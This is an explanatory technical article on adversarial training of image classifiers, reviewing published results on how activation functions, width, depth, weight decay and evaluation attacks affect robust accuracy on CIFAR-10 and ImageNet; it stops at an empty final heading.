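# Activation functions, width and depth in adversarially trained networks

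## What is adversarial training, and which parts of a network are in question?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually one that labels images, to keep giving the right answer after someone has altered the input to fool it. At each training step, an attack changes every image slightly, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's error. The network then learns from the changed images instead of the originals. Accuracy under attack depends on the training loss, the amount of data and the network itself. The network features in question here are the activation function (the simple curve that each unit applies to its input), the width (how many channels each layer has) and the depth (how many layers there are).

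### Perturbations and their limits

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it as successful when δ lies inside a permitted set and the classifier's highest-scoring class for x + δ differs from the correct label y. The most common permitted set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, where no colour value of any pixel may change by more than ε.

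On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, the usual limit is ε = 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each of an image's 3,072 values may therefore change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the limit is 4/255. Researchers chose these limits so that no allowed change should alter an image's true label. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker could also rotate an image or shift its colours.

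Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images, and robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size; the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Papers instead report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A weak attack makes this figure too high, so it means little unless the paper names the attack.

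### An attack inside a training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed a maximisation inside that minimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

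The inner part is the attack, which searches for the permitted δ that most increases the loss on each image under the current weights. The outer part is the usual weight update, computed on the attacked images. Training alternates between the two for each batch.

For the inner part the usual tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point inside the limit and repeats one step:

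$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\big)\Big)$$

For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction of change that would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and the attack moves every value by the same amount α. The clip then returns any value that has passed the limit to the limit. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. The seven-step attack is called PGD-7. If a pixel value starts 3/255 above its original and receives three upward steps, it would end up 9/255 above the original, so the clip returns it to 8/255 above.

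For the outer part, the training program holds the δ it has found fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. This step needs justification because δ itself depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, which shows that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem if the function is continuously differentiable. Their networks did not meet this condition because ReLU has a kink, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so they relied on experiments. PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around the same image ended at very similar loss values, and the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training. The resulting CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under PGD-20. They also found that robustness needs larger networks than clean accuracy does.

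Adversarial training with PGD-10 takes ten gradient computations to build each attacked batch and an eleventh to update the weights. The compute needed for a single pass through the network therefore matters a lot when choosing an architecture.

One widely used variant changes the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: images that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

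$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted class probabilities move under attack, and it needs no label. The weight β (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ) controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. When they raised it from 1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, a small residual network, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 44.7% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. If a comparison of architectures uses a different β for each, β alone can therefore produce a difference of several points.

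### How researchers measure robustness

PGD with a fixed step size has often overstated robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced these failures partly to the step size, which the user has to choose, and partly to the cross-entropy loss. If a network's output scores are very large, its probability for the correct class is so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to step in. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant doesn't change the network's decisions, but it can make the attack fail.

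Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm on a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling cannot affect;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class;
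- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and only queries the network's outputs.

None of the four attacks needs tuning for a particular defence. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them they measured robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below the reported figure.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Its maintainers rerun the evaluation and record a lower robust accuracy if another attack produces one. They exclude models whose gradients are zero by design, models with random components and models that solve an optimisation problem at test time, because such features tend to obstruct standard attacks without making the classifier more robust. They also mark entries trained on extra data, which Croce and colleagues say gives a clear advantage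 in clean and robust accuracy.

The choice of attack can affect measured robustness more than the choice of network. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained one large model with MART, a TRADES-like loss. The model's accuracy was 71.1% under PGD-20 and 60.6% under a stronger suite that combined parts of AutoAttack with the MultiTargeted attack. Their suite agrees closely with AutoAttack, giving 53.38% on one published model where AutoAttack gave 53.42%.

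When training stops matters almost as much. Longer training seldom hurts test accuracy in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it does hurt robust test accuracy in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their network's robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of the run, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried, including ImageNet, where the drop was 22.8 points.

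The most effective remedy was early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. With it, Rice and colleagues brought standard adversarial training level with TRADES, at 43.2% against 43.4% robust error under PGD. Gowal and colleagues also stopped both methods early but evaluated them with the stronger suite, and they still found TRADES ahead, at 51.9% against 50.8% robust accuracy. They chose the checkpoint on a separate validation set, whereas Rice and colleagues chose theirs on the test set for this comparison, which slightly inflates the result. When two architectures are compared using the best checkpoint of one and the last checkpoint of the other, a gap of eight points may come entirely from the stopping rule.

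### Activation functions

Between its linear layers, a network applies a fixed activation function σ to each number. For years the default was ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The main alternatives have a similar shape but round off ReLU's corner at zero. In the table, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density.

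| Activation | Formula | First derivative | Value at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 for x < 0, 1 for x > 0 | 0 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | sigmoid(x) | 0.31 |
| Parametric softplus | (1/α) · log(1 + exp(αx)) | sigmoid(αx) | close to 0 for large α |
| SiLU | x · sigmoid(x) | sigmoid(x) + x · sigmoid(x) · (1 − sigmoid(x)) | −0.27 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | Φ(x) + x · φ(x) | −0.16 |

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, call an activation smooth if its first derivative is continuous everywhere. ReLU is not smooth, because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The other four activations are smooth. Parametric softplus can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely. As α grows, its derivative rises from 0 to 1 over an ever narrower interval, but it never jumps. SiLU and GELU also differ from ReLU in shape, since both dip below zero for negative inputs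 and then return towards zero as the input becomes more negative. Replacing ReLU with SiLU in an experiment therefore changes both smoothness and shape.

Why the derivative should matter more here than in ordinary training becomes clear from a single layer. Let the layer compute h = σ(Wx), let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h, and let ⊙ stand for multiplication entry by entry. Then

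$$\nabla_x L = W^{\top}\big(\sigma'(Wx)\odot g\big), \qquad \nabla_W L = \big(\sigma'(Wx)\odot g\big)\,x^{\top}$$

Adversarial training uses the left-hand gradient, carried back to the input image, to build the attack, then uses the right-hand one to update the weights. Ordinary training uses only the right-hand one. Both gradients contain the factor σ′(Wx), and Xie and colleagues based their claim that ReLU weakens adversarial training on the use of this factor in both steps.

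### Width, depth and cost in a Wide ResNet

Most of the CIFAR-10 evidence comes from Wide ResNets, which *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) calls the "de facto architecture of choice" for robust models. Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced them in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) for ordinary classification, as an alternative to residual networks that had grown to a thousand very thin layers.

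The network is built from residual blocks. Each block adds a correction F(x) to its input x, where F consists of two 3×3 convolutions, each preceded by normalisation and an activation. A convolution turns one stack of feature maps, called channels, into another. The blocks form three stages, with 16k channels at 32×32 resolution, 32k at 16×16, and 64k at 8×8, where k is the widening factor. Setting k = 1 gives the original thin network.

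In the name WRN-d-k, d is the number of convolutional layers. The network has three stages, each with N blocks of two convolutions, which gives 6N layers. The other four are the opening convolution and three small ones that adjust the shortcut where the number of channels changes. The depth is therefore d = 6N + 4, a formula that *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) also uses.

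| Network | Blocks per stage | Channels in the three stages | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | (28 − 4) / 6 = 4 | 160, 320, 640 | about 36 million |
| WRN-70-16 | (70 − 4) / 6 = 11 | 256, 512, 1,024 | about 267 million |

The number of parameters grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width, because a convolution has a 3×3 filter for every pair of input and output channels. From WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, the number of blocks rises by a factor of 2.75 and the width by 1.6. This predicts about 2.75 × 1.6² ≈ 7.0 times as many parameters, close to the actual ratio of 7.3.

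The other measure of size is computation, in FLOPs (floating-point operations), though many papers count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. A convolution applies its filters at every position of the image, so the number of multiply-adds is its parameter count times the number of positions. Calculated from the layer sizes, the total per image is about 5.2 billion multiply-adds for WRN-28-10 and about 39 billion for WRN-70-16.

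From one stage to the next, the number of channels doubles and the number of positions falls to a quarter, so a typical convolution has four times as many parameters but uses the same number of FLOPs. In WRN-28-10, the last stage holds about three quarters of the parameters but accounts for only about a third of the computation. Two networks with equal parameter counts can therefore differ considerably in FLOPs if they distribute their blocks differently across stages, and a result "at equal size" depends on whether parameters or FLOPs were held equal.

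### How large a difference counts

Two runs of the same adversarial training setup that differ only in random seed reach different accuracies. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 ten times on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, ReLU and PGD-10. Robust accuracy under their combined attack suite was 50.80 ± 0.23%, and clean accuracy was 84.85 ± 1.20%. With 500,000 extra images, robust accuracy was 58.41 ± 0.25% and clean accuracy was 90.93 ± 0.25%.

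If the ± is a standard deviation, which is the natural reading, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points of robust accuracy. A gap of 0.3 points between two architectures, each trained once, could then easily be chance, while a gap of 0.7 suggests a real difference. Clean accuracy without extra data is about five times noisier, so a change of one or even two points can be chance. These figures come from one network and one training recipe, and the noise may well differ for a network seven times the size.

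## Why was ReLU thought to weaken adversarial training?

Xie and colleagues reported in 2020 that replacing the ReLU activations in an ImageNet classifier with SiLU, while keeping the same layers and number of parameters, raised robust accuracy under PGD-200 from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy by 0.9 points. Until then, many researchers had assumed that a network's architecture, apart from its size, mattered little for its robustness.

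Xie and colleagues argued that ReLU weakens adversarial training because its derivative jumps at zero, which harms both the construction of attacks during training and the weight updates. They proposed smooth adversarial training, which replaces ReLU with smooth activation functions.

The main comparisons use ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers and about 25 million parameters, and a perturbation limit of 4/255. Training uses PGD with a single step to save compute, so each weight update needs only two gradient computations. Testing uses 200 steps, because a network can learn to resist a single-step attack and still be easy to fool with a longer one.

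### Smoothing only the gradient

Suppose a ReLU unit's input is 0.02 when the attack computes its gradient. The derivative there is 1, so the unit passes the gradient back unchanged. If a tiny change to the image moves the input to −0.02, the derivative becomes 0 and the unit passes nothing back. The attack's step may push many units across zero, so the direction computed before the step may be a poor one at the point where the step ends. The weight update contains the same derivative, so it too can change abruptly when the image changes slightly.

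Xie and colleagues tested this idea by changing the gradient without changing the network's output. They kept ReLU in the forward pass, which computes the prediction, but in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, they replaced ReLU's derivative with that of parametric softplus, sigmoid(αx), with α = 10. This derivative is 0.55 at an input of 0.02 and 0.45 at −0.02, so it changes little when the input crosses zero. At an input of 0.5 it is 0.993, close to ReLU's derivative of 1. The substitution therefore mainly affects units whose inputs are close to zero.

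Training has two backward passes, one for the attack and one for the weights, so they could smooth either or both.

| Smoothed derivative used for | Robust accuracy under PGD-200 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| neither (ordinary ReLU training) | 33.0% | |
| the attack | 34.5% | +1.5 |
| the weight update | 35.8% | +2.8 |
| both | 36.9% | +3.9 |

All four networks use ReLU in the forward pass, so they compute the same kind of function at test time, and the differences must come from training. The two separate gains add up to 4.3 points, close to the combined gain of 3.9, so the two effects seem largely independent.

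The probe doesn't explain why a kink should hurt the weight update only when the training images are adversarial. Most of the gain came from the weight update, yet ordinary training uses the same derivative for its weight updates, and ReLU works well there. The smoothed derivative also isn't the true derivative of the function in the forward pass. At an input of −0.1, ReLU's derivative is 0 and the substitute is 0.27, so units that ReLU had switched off receive some gradient. That extra gradient could have produced the gain, whether or not continuity matters.

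### Replacing the activation itself

The next step was to use a smooth function in both the forward and backward passes, so that the gradient matches the function again. With parametric softplus, robust accuracy under PGD-200 reached 38.7%, which is 1.8 points above the best result from the probe. With SiLU it reached 42.3%. Smoothing only the backward pass gained 3.9 of the 9.3 points between ReLU and SiLU, and the other 5.4 came only when the forward pass changed too.

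SiLU's non-zero outputs for negative inputs, or the gradient that flows through them, might be what helps, and not its smoothness. To separate the two, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is exactly zero for every negative input:

$$\mathrm{SmoothReLU}(x) = \begin{cases} x - \dfrac{1}{\alpha}\log(\alpha x + 1) & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

For positive inputs, its derivative is αx / (αx + 1). This is 0 at x = 0, matching the zero slope for negative inputs, so the slope doesn't jump there. It approaches 1 as x grows. With α = 100, the slope is 0.5 at x = 0.01 and 0.91 at x = 0.1. Larger values of α bring the curve closer to ReLU. Each layer has its own α, which is learned together with the weights.

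SmoothReLU reached 40.3%, 7.3 points above ReLU, so a network can get most of the benefit without responding to negative inputs. This result also resolves the worry about the probe, because SmoothReLU passes no gradient through units with negative inputs. The smooth functions range from 38.7% for parametric softplus to 42.3% for SiLU, a spread that can't be explained by dividing functions into smooth and non-smooth.

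### Breaking the smoothness on purpose

The second control runs in the opposite direction. ELU, the exponential linear unit, leaves positive inputs unchanged and bends negative ones towards a floor at −α. CELU is a variant that has the same floor but approaches it differently. For negative inputs the formulas are

$$\mathrm{ELU}(x) = \alpha\,(e^{x} - 1), \qquad \mathrm{CELU}(x) = \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1)$$

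Just above zero, ELU and CELU both have slope 1. Just below zero, CELU still has slope 1, but ELU has slope α. CELU is therefore smooth for any α, while ELU is smooth only at α = 1, where the two functions are identical. Raising α above 1 lets both functions reach lower values, but it creates a jump in slope at zero only in ELU.

Xie and colleagues varied α from 1 to 2 in ELU and CELU. ELU did best at α = 1 and lost up to 7.9 points of robust accuracy under PGD-200 as α rose. CELU lost at most 0.5 points. They report ELU's best result as 41.4% in the text and 41.1% in the table. The table is probably right, since 41.1 minus the stated loss of 7.9 gives the 33.2% they report for α = 2.

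At α = 2, ELU's slope drops from 2 to 1 at zero, a jump of the same size as ReLU's, and its 33.2% is almost the same as ReLU's 33.0%, though the match may be a coincidence. Continuity is not the only difference between ELU and CELU at this setting. ELU's slope just below zero is 2, so it doubles small changes in slightly negative inputs, and an attack works by accumulating small changes from layer to layer. CELU's slope never exceeds 1. Comparing the two rules out the lower floor as the cause of ELU's losses, but not the steeper slope.

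Xie and colleagues did not report how much their results vary between random seeds, so the smallest differences are hard to interpret. If training noise on ImageNet is similar to what Gowal and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, CELU's 0.5-point difference could be chance. It would be hard to explain the 1.5-point difference from smoothing only the attack as chance, and impossible to explain losses of seven or eight points that way.

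### Spending more compute on ReLU

If ReLU's poor gradients make the training attack weak, a longer attack might compensate. Xie and colleagues added a second attack step when training the ReLU network, which increased the gradient computations per update from two to three and raised robust accuracy under PGD-200 by 0.6 points. They also doubled the number of training epochs, and robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The drop is consistent with the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues had described earlier that year.

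Neither remedy came close to the 9.3 points gained from SiLU, which needs no additional attack steps or epochs. Adding a second attack step is a mild test, however. The jump should weaken the attack most in one-step training, because the attack has only one gradient and can't correct its course, whereas a ten-step attack recomputes the gradient after each step. Xie and colleagues' results show that a second step helps little, but not how large the gap between ReLU and SiLU would be in training with PGD-10.

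### Gradient masking

PGD, the attack used to measure the improvement, relies on the network's gradient, which depends on the activation function. Changing the activation could therefore raise the measured accuracy by making PGD fail, without making the network any harder to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist near the image, but the gradients no longer lead an attack to them. The gradients may be so small that they round to zero, or they may change direction so erratically from point to point that each step of the attack undoes the last.

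Xie and colleagues checked their SiLU network for masking. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they increased the number of attack steps up to 200, as it should when gradients are informative, and they judged that the attack had converged by the end. Accuracy also fell when they raised the perturbation limit. Very large perturbations can erase the content of an image, so high accuracy under them would have shown that the attack was failing. They also plotted the loss around randomly chosen images and found a smoother surface with SiLU than with ReLU, which is evidence against erratic gradients.

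These checks catch crude failures well but are less reliable at catching the fault that Croce and Hein traced to the cross-entropy loss, where very large output scores leave PGD with no usable gradient. The attack then stops making progress, which looks like convergence. The MART model lost more than ten points under Gowal and colleagues' stronger suite, which shows how much PGD can overstate robustness. AutoAttack was designed to catch this fault, but it appeared only three months before Xie and colleagues posted their paper, and they relied on PGD.

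Xie and colleagues released their trained models, but no AutoAttack score for them seems to have appeared since. Croce and colleagues maintain a collection of downloadable models for RobustBench, which in May 2026 listed 29 robust ImageNet models at the 4/255 limit, none of them from Xie and colleagues.

### The same comparison under AutoAttack

The nearest substitute is a pair of networks from a follow-up project. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained one ResNet-50 with ReLU and another with GELU. They trained both for 100 epochs with one-step attacks at 4/255 and tested them on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Xie was a co-author, so this isn't an independent replication, but the models were new and the evaluation included AutoAttack.

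| Attack | ReLU | GELU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean accuracy) | 66.77% | 67.38% | 0.61 |
| PGD-5 | 38.70% | 44.01% | 5.31 |
| PGD-10 | 34.19% | 40.98% | 6.79 |
| PGD-50 | 32.47% | 40.28% | 7.81 |
| PGD-100 | 32.26% | 40.27% | 8.01 |
| AutoAttack | 26.41% | 35.51% | 9.10 |

GELU's lead over ReLU grew with each stronger attack, from 5.3 points under PGD-5 to 9.1 under AutoAttack. It would have shrunk if GELU had merely masked the gradients. The original argument predicts this pattern. A jump in the gradient that weakens a one-step attack in training should also weaken PGD at test time, so PGD should overstate the robustness of a ReLU network more than that of a smooth one. From PGD-100 to AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell by 5.9 points for the ReLU network and 4.8 for the GELU network.

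ReLU's robust accuracy under PGD-100, 32.26%, is close to the 33.0% that Xie and colleagues measured under PGD-200. If their models lost as much accuracy under AutoAttack as these did, ReLU would score about 27% and SiLU about 37.5%. This is a rough estimate because the SiLU figure uses a correction measured on a different smooth function. It suggests that the published robust accuracies are several points too high but that the gap between ReLU and SiLU is about right.

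Bai and colleagues ran the comparison to test other researchers' reports that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are more robust than convolutional networks. DeiT-S, a small transformer with about 22 million parameters, had higher accuracy than the ReLU ResNet-50 under PGD-100 (40.32% against 32.26%). Bai and colleagues then applied parts of the transformer's training set-up to the ResNet-50. The transformer's optimiser made adversarial training collapse, and its strong data augmentation made training unstable. When they replaced ReLU with GELU, the transformer's activation, the two networks were almost equal under AutoAttack, at 35.51% and 35.50%. In this comparison, changing the activation function was enough to remove the advantage that others had credited to the transformer design.

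### A strong baseline and a different first layer

The gain from a smooth activation depends on how robust the ReLU network it replaces was. RobustBench contains three adversarially trained ResNet-50s with ReLU, and their robust accuracies under AutoAttack are 26.24%, 29.22% and 34.96%. The lowest came from one-step training and almost equals the 26.41% of Bai and colleagues' ReLU network. The highest is within a point of their GELU network, though the ReLU network's clean accuracy is 3.4 points lower. Because the three networks share an architecture, the 8.7 points between the best and the worst come from the training recipe. Xie and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both measured the gain from a smooth activation against ReLU networks near the bottom of this range.

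Croce and Hein (2022) independently confirmed the robust accuracy that Bai and colleagues reported for a GELU network. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, they tested Bai and colleagues' network with the two PGD-based attacks from AutoAttack and measured 36.7% robust accuracy. They then trained their own ResNet-50 with GELU for 100 epochs and again got 36.7%. They used only 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so both figures agree with the 35.51% that Bai and colleagues reported. They did not train a ReLU network in the same way, so their results don't measure the gap between GELU and ReLU.

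They did compare the two activations in an experiment that needed less compute, with 16 epochs of one-step training starting from an ordinarily trained network. They changed one component of the ResNet-50 at a time, and sometimes several together. One change replaced the first layer, a convolution whose filter positions overlap, with a "patchified" layer that cuts the image into separate squares and processes each on its own, as transformers do. Another introduced depth-wise convolution, which filters each channel separately.

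| Network | ReLU | GELU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 29.6% | 1.5 |
| patchified first layer | 27.4% | 33.4% | 6.0 |
| patchified first layer and wider depth-wise convolutions | 29.1% | 35.0% | 5.9 |

In the standard network, GELU's gain was 15 images out of 1,000, too few to distinguish from chance. With the patchified first layer, the gain was about 6 points, and it persisted when Croce and Hein also changed the convolutions. The patchified layer by itself did not improve the ReLU network.

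The 1.5-point difference is much smaller than the 9.1 points that Bai and colleagues found for the same change in the same architecture. The short schedule probably explains part of this. Croce and Hein's GELU ResNet-50 reached 29.6% after the 16 epochs of this experiment and 36.7% after 100. They also used a different optimiser and started from pretrained weights, which had already adapted to the activation during ordinary training. Any of these could have narrowed the gap, but the experiment did not vary them separately.

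Xie and colleagues then applied smooth activations to much larger networks and noted exceptions to the benefit on CIFAR-10. But the experiments supporting their explanation (the backward-pass probe, SmoothReLU and the comparison of ELU with CELU) all used a single architecture with one-step training, the setting where a misleading gradient can do the most harm.

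## Does the gain from smooth activations hold on other datasets and training recipes?

The gain is large on ImageNet and small or absent elsewhere. Two teams that trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with one-step attacks gained about nine points of robust accuracy by replacing ReLU with a smooth activation. On CIFAR-10, which most studies of adversarial training use, the same replacement has gained about two points at best, and several smooth functions have done worse than ReLU. Teams that tested the same functions on CIFAR-10 have also ranked them differently.

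### One-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues ran an early check on CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 with a one-step attack whose step size was the full limit of 8/255 and testing it with AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points of robust accuracy and GELU beat it by 0.7, with clean accuracy about the same. SmoothReLU's gain was between those two. SiLU, their best activation on ImageNet, did clearly worse than ReLU, as did ELU.

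SiLU and ELU also had higher training error than ReLU, by 4.1% and 10.6%. The networks had trouble fitting the training set, so overfitting can't explain these two failures. Xie and colleagues suspected the training settings, to which adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive, and left the search for better ones to later work.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, repeated the comparison on the same network, training for 110 epochs with a ten-step attack and keeping the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10. Softplus again beat ReLU, with 54.3% accuracy under PGD-10 to ReLU's 53.6%. GELU was 1.4 points below ReLU under PGD-10 and 2.1 points below it in clean accuracy. They did not test SiLU.

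Gowal and colleagues trained a larger network, WRN-28-10, also with a ten-step attack. They trained each version once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images, and measured robust accuracy with their combined attack suite.

| Activation | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Change from ReLU | Robust accuracy, with extra data | Change from ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50.80% | | 58.41% | |
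| SiLU | 51.40% | +0.60 | 59.54% | +1.13 |
| Leaky ReLU | 51.00% | +0.20 | 58.55% | +0.14 |
| GELU | 50.66% | −0.14 | 59.37% | +0.96 |
| Softplus | 50.61% | −0.19 | 57.83% | −0.58 |
| ELU | 49.20% | −1.60 | 56.48% | −1.93 |

SiLU came first both with and without extra data. Gowal and colleagues report a gain of 0.8 points for it without extra data in their text, but the accuracies in their table differ by only 0.60 points. GELU moved from fourth place without extra data to second with it, while the other activations kept their order. On CIFAR-10 alone, the four activations from leaky ReLU down to softplus are within 0.4 points of each other.

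The ReLU figures are averages over ten runs, with a spread of about 0.25 points. For each of the other activations, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that did better on a validation set, which favours the alternatives by perhaps 0.1 points. SiLU's gain of 0.60 points is therefore probably real but small, and its gain of 1.13 points with extra data is unlikely to be due to chance. ELU does worse than ReLU by equally clear margins, even though it is smooth at its usual setting of α = 1. Gowal and colleagues concluded that smoothness isn't reliably associated with robustness on CIFAR-10 and that ReLU "remains a good choice".

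Pang and colleagues explained their own ranking differently, suggesting that networks trained on CIFAR-10 do better with activations that never go below zero. In their experiment, ReLU beat three activations that return negative values: ELU, tanh and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. The WRN-28-10 results suggest otherwise, since SiLU came first even though it goes below zero, and softplus, which never does, did worse than ReLU.

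The ranking from Pang and colleagues also rests on an uneven comparison. They trained ELU, CELU, SELU (a rescaled ELU) and tanh with one tenth of ReLU's weight decay, because the usual value made these networks much worse. The lower value may also have hurt their results, for a different reason.

The disagreement over softplus may arise partly because the papers tested different versions under the same name. Pang and colleagues took their activation settings from the ImageNet experiments of Xie and colleagues, who set α = 10 in parametric softplus. Gowal and colleagues list softplus without a parameter, which suggests the plain version with α = 1. The α = 10 version is closer to ReLU. At an input of zero, where ReLU returns 0, it returns 0.07 and plain softplus returns 0.69.

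### Smaller gains in larger networks

Softplus helped Pang and colleagues on the ResNet-18, so they tried it on two Wide ResNets, WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20. They trained each with standard adversarial training, with TRADES at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and with TRADES at a nearly identical limit of 0.031. That gives six pairs of networks that differ only in the activation. Under AutoAttack, softplus changed robust accuracy by between −0.44 and +0.51 points, with an average change of 0.04. It lowered clean accuracy in five of the six pairs, by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

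They concluded that a smooth activation helps more when the network is too small for the task, but their CIFAR-10 evidence for this is weak. The gain on the ResNet-18 was 0.7 points, measured only under PGD-10, and they did not report the spread between runs. The choice of attack can also reverse differences this small. On the WRN-34-10 with standard adversarial training, softplus was 0.2 points behind ReLU under PGD-10 but 0.5 points ahead under AutoAttack.

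The same trend is much clearer on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues trained larger networks with SiLU and ReLU, and the gap between the two activations narrowed in every case.

| Network on ImageNet | ReLU, PGD-200 | SiLU, PGD-200 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0% | 42.3% | 9.3 |
| ResNet-50 with wider, grouped convolutions (ResNeXt-50-32x8d) | 36.7% | 45.1% | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50 on larger images (380 pixels instead of 224) | 36.9% | 44.1% | 7.2 |
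| ResNet-152, three times as deep | 39.4% | 46.0% | 6.6 |
| ResNeXt-152-32x8d on 380-pixel images | 46.3% | 51.2% | 4.9 |

The gain fell by almost half from the smallest network to the largest. Larger networks had fewer errors left to correct, but that explains only part of the drop, because SiLU removed 14% of ReLU's errors under attack in the ResNet-50 and only 9% in the largest network. The gain in the largest network was still 4.9 points, far larger than any on CIFAR-10, so network size can account for only part of the difference between the two datasets.

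### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, which keeps weights from growing large. Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 published adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10 and found three weight decay values: 1×10⁻⁴ in four methods, 2×10⁻⁴ in nine and 5×10⁻⁴ in eight. They then trained a WRN-34-10 with ReLU at each value and changed nothing else.

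| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 5×10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Raising weight decay from the lowest value to the highest increased robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points and hardly changed clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues also found a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ best on their WRN-28-10, and lost about five points without any. Pang and colleagues found that replacing stochastic gradient descent with the Adam optimiser lowered a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy by 4.5 points. Each of these effects is several times larger than the gain from any activation on the Wide ResNets.

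An activation comparison at a single weight decay may therefore favour whichever activation suits that value. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* compared ReLU with SiLU, GELU and softplus, first choosing the best of the three common weight decay values for each. The best value differed between activations and was usually towards the high end of the range. The researchers then trained networks of many sizes with each activation at its best weight decay, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes). Their basic recipe was TRADES for 100 epochs, with ten attack steps on the CIFAR datasets and seven on Tiny-ImageNet.

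In most combinations of dataset and network size, no smooth activation beat ReLU. This is the strongest evidence against a general advantage for smooth activations, because the researchers repeated their experiments with different random seeds, unlike most of the other CIFAR-10 comparisons. They kept ReLU in the residual block they later designed.

### Exempting batch normalisation

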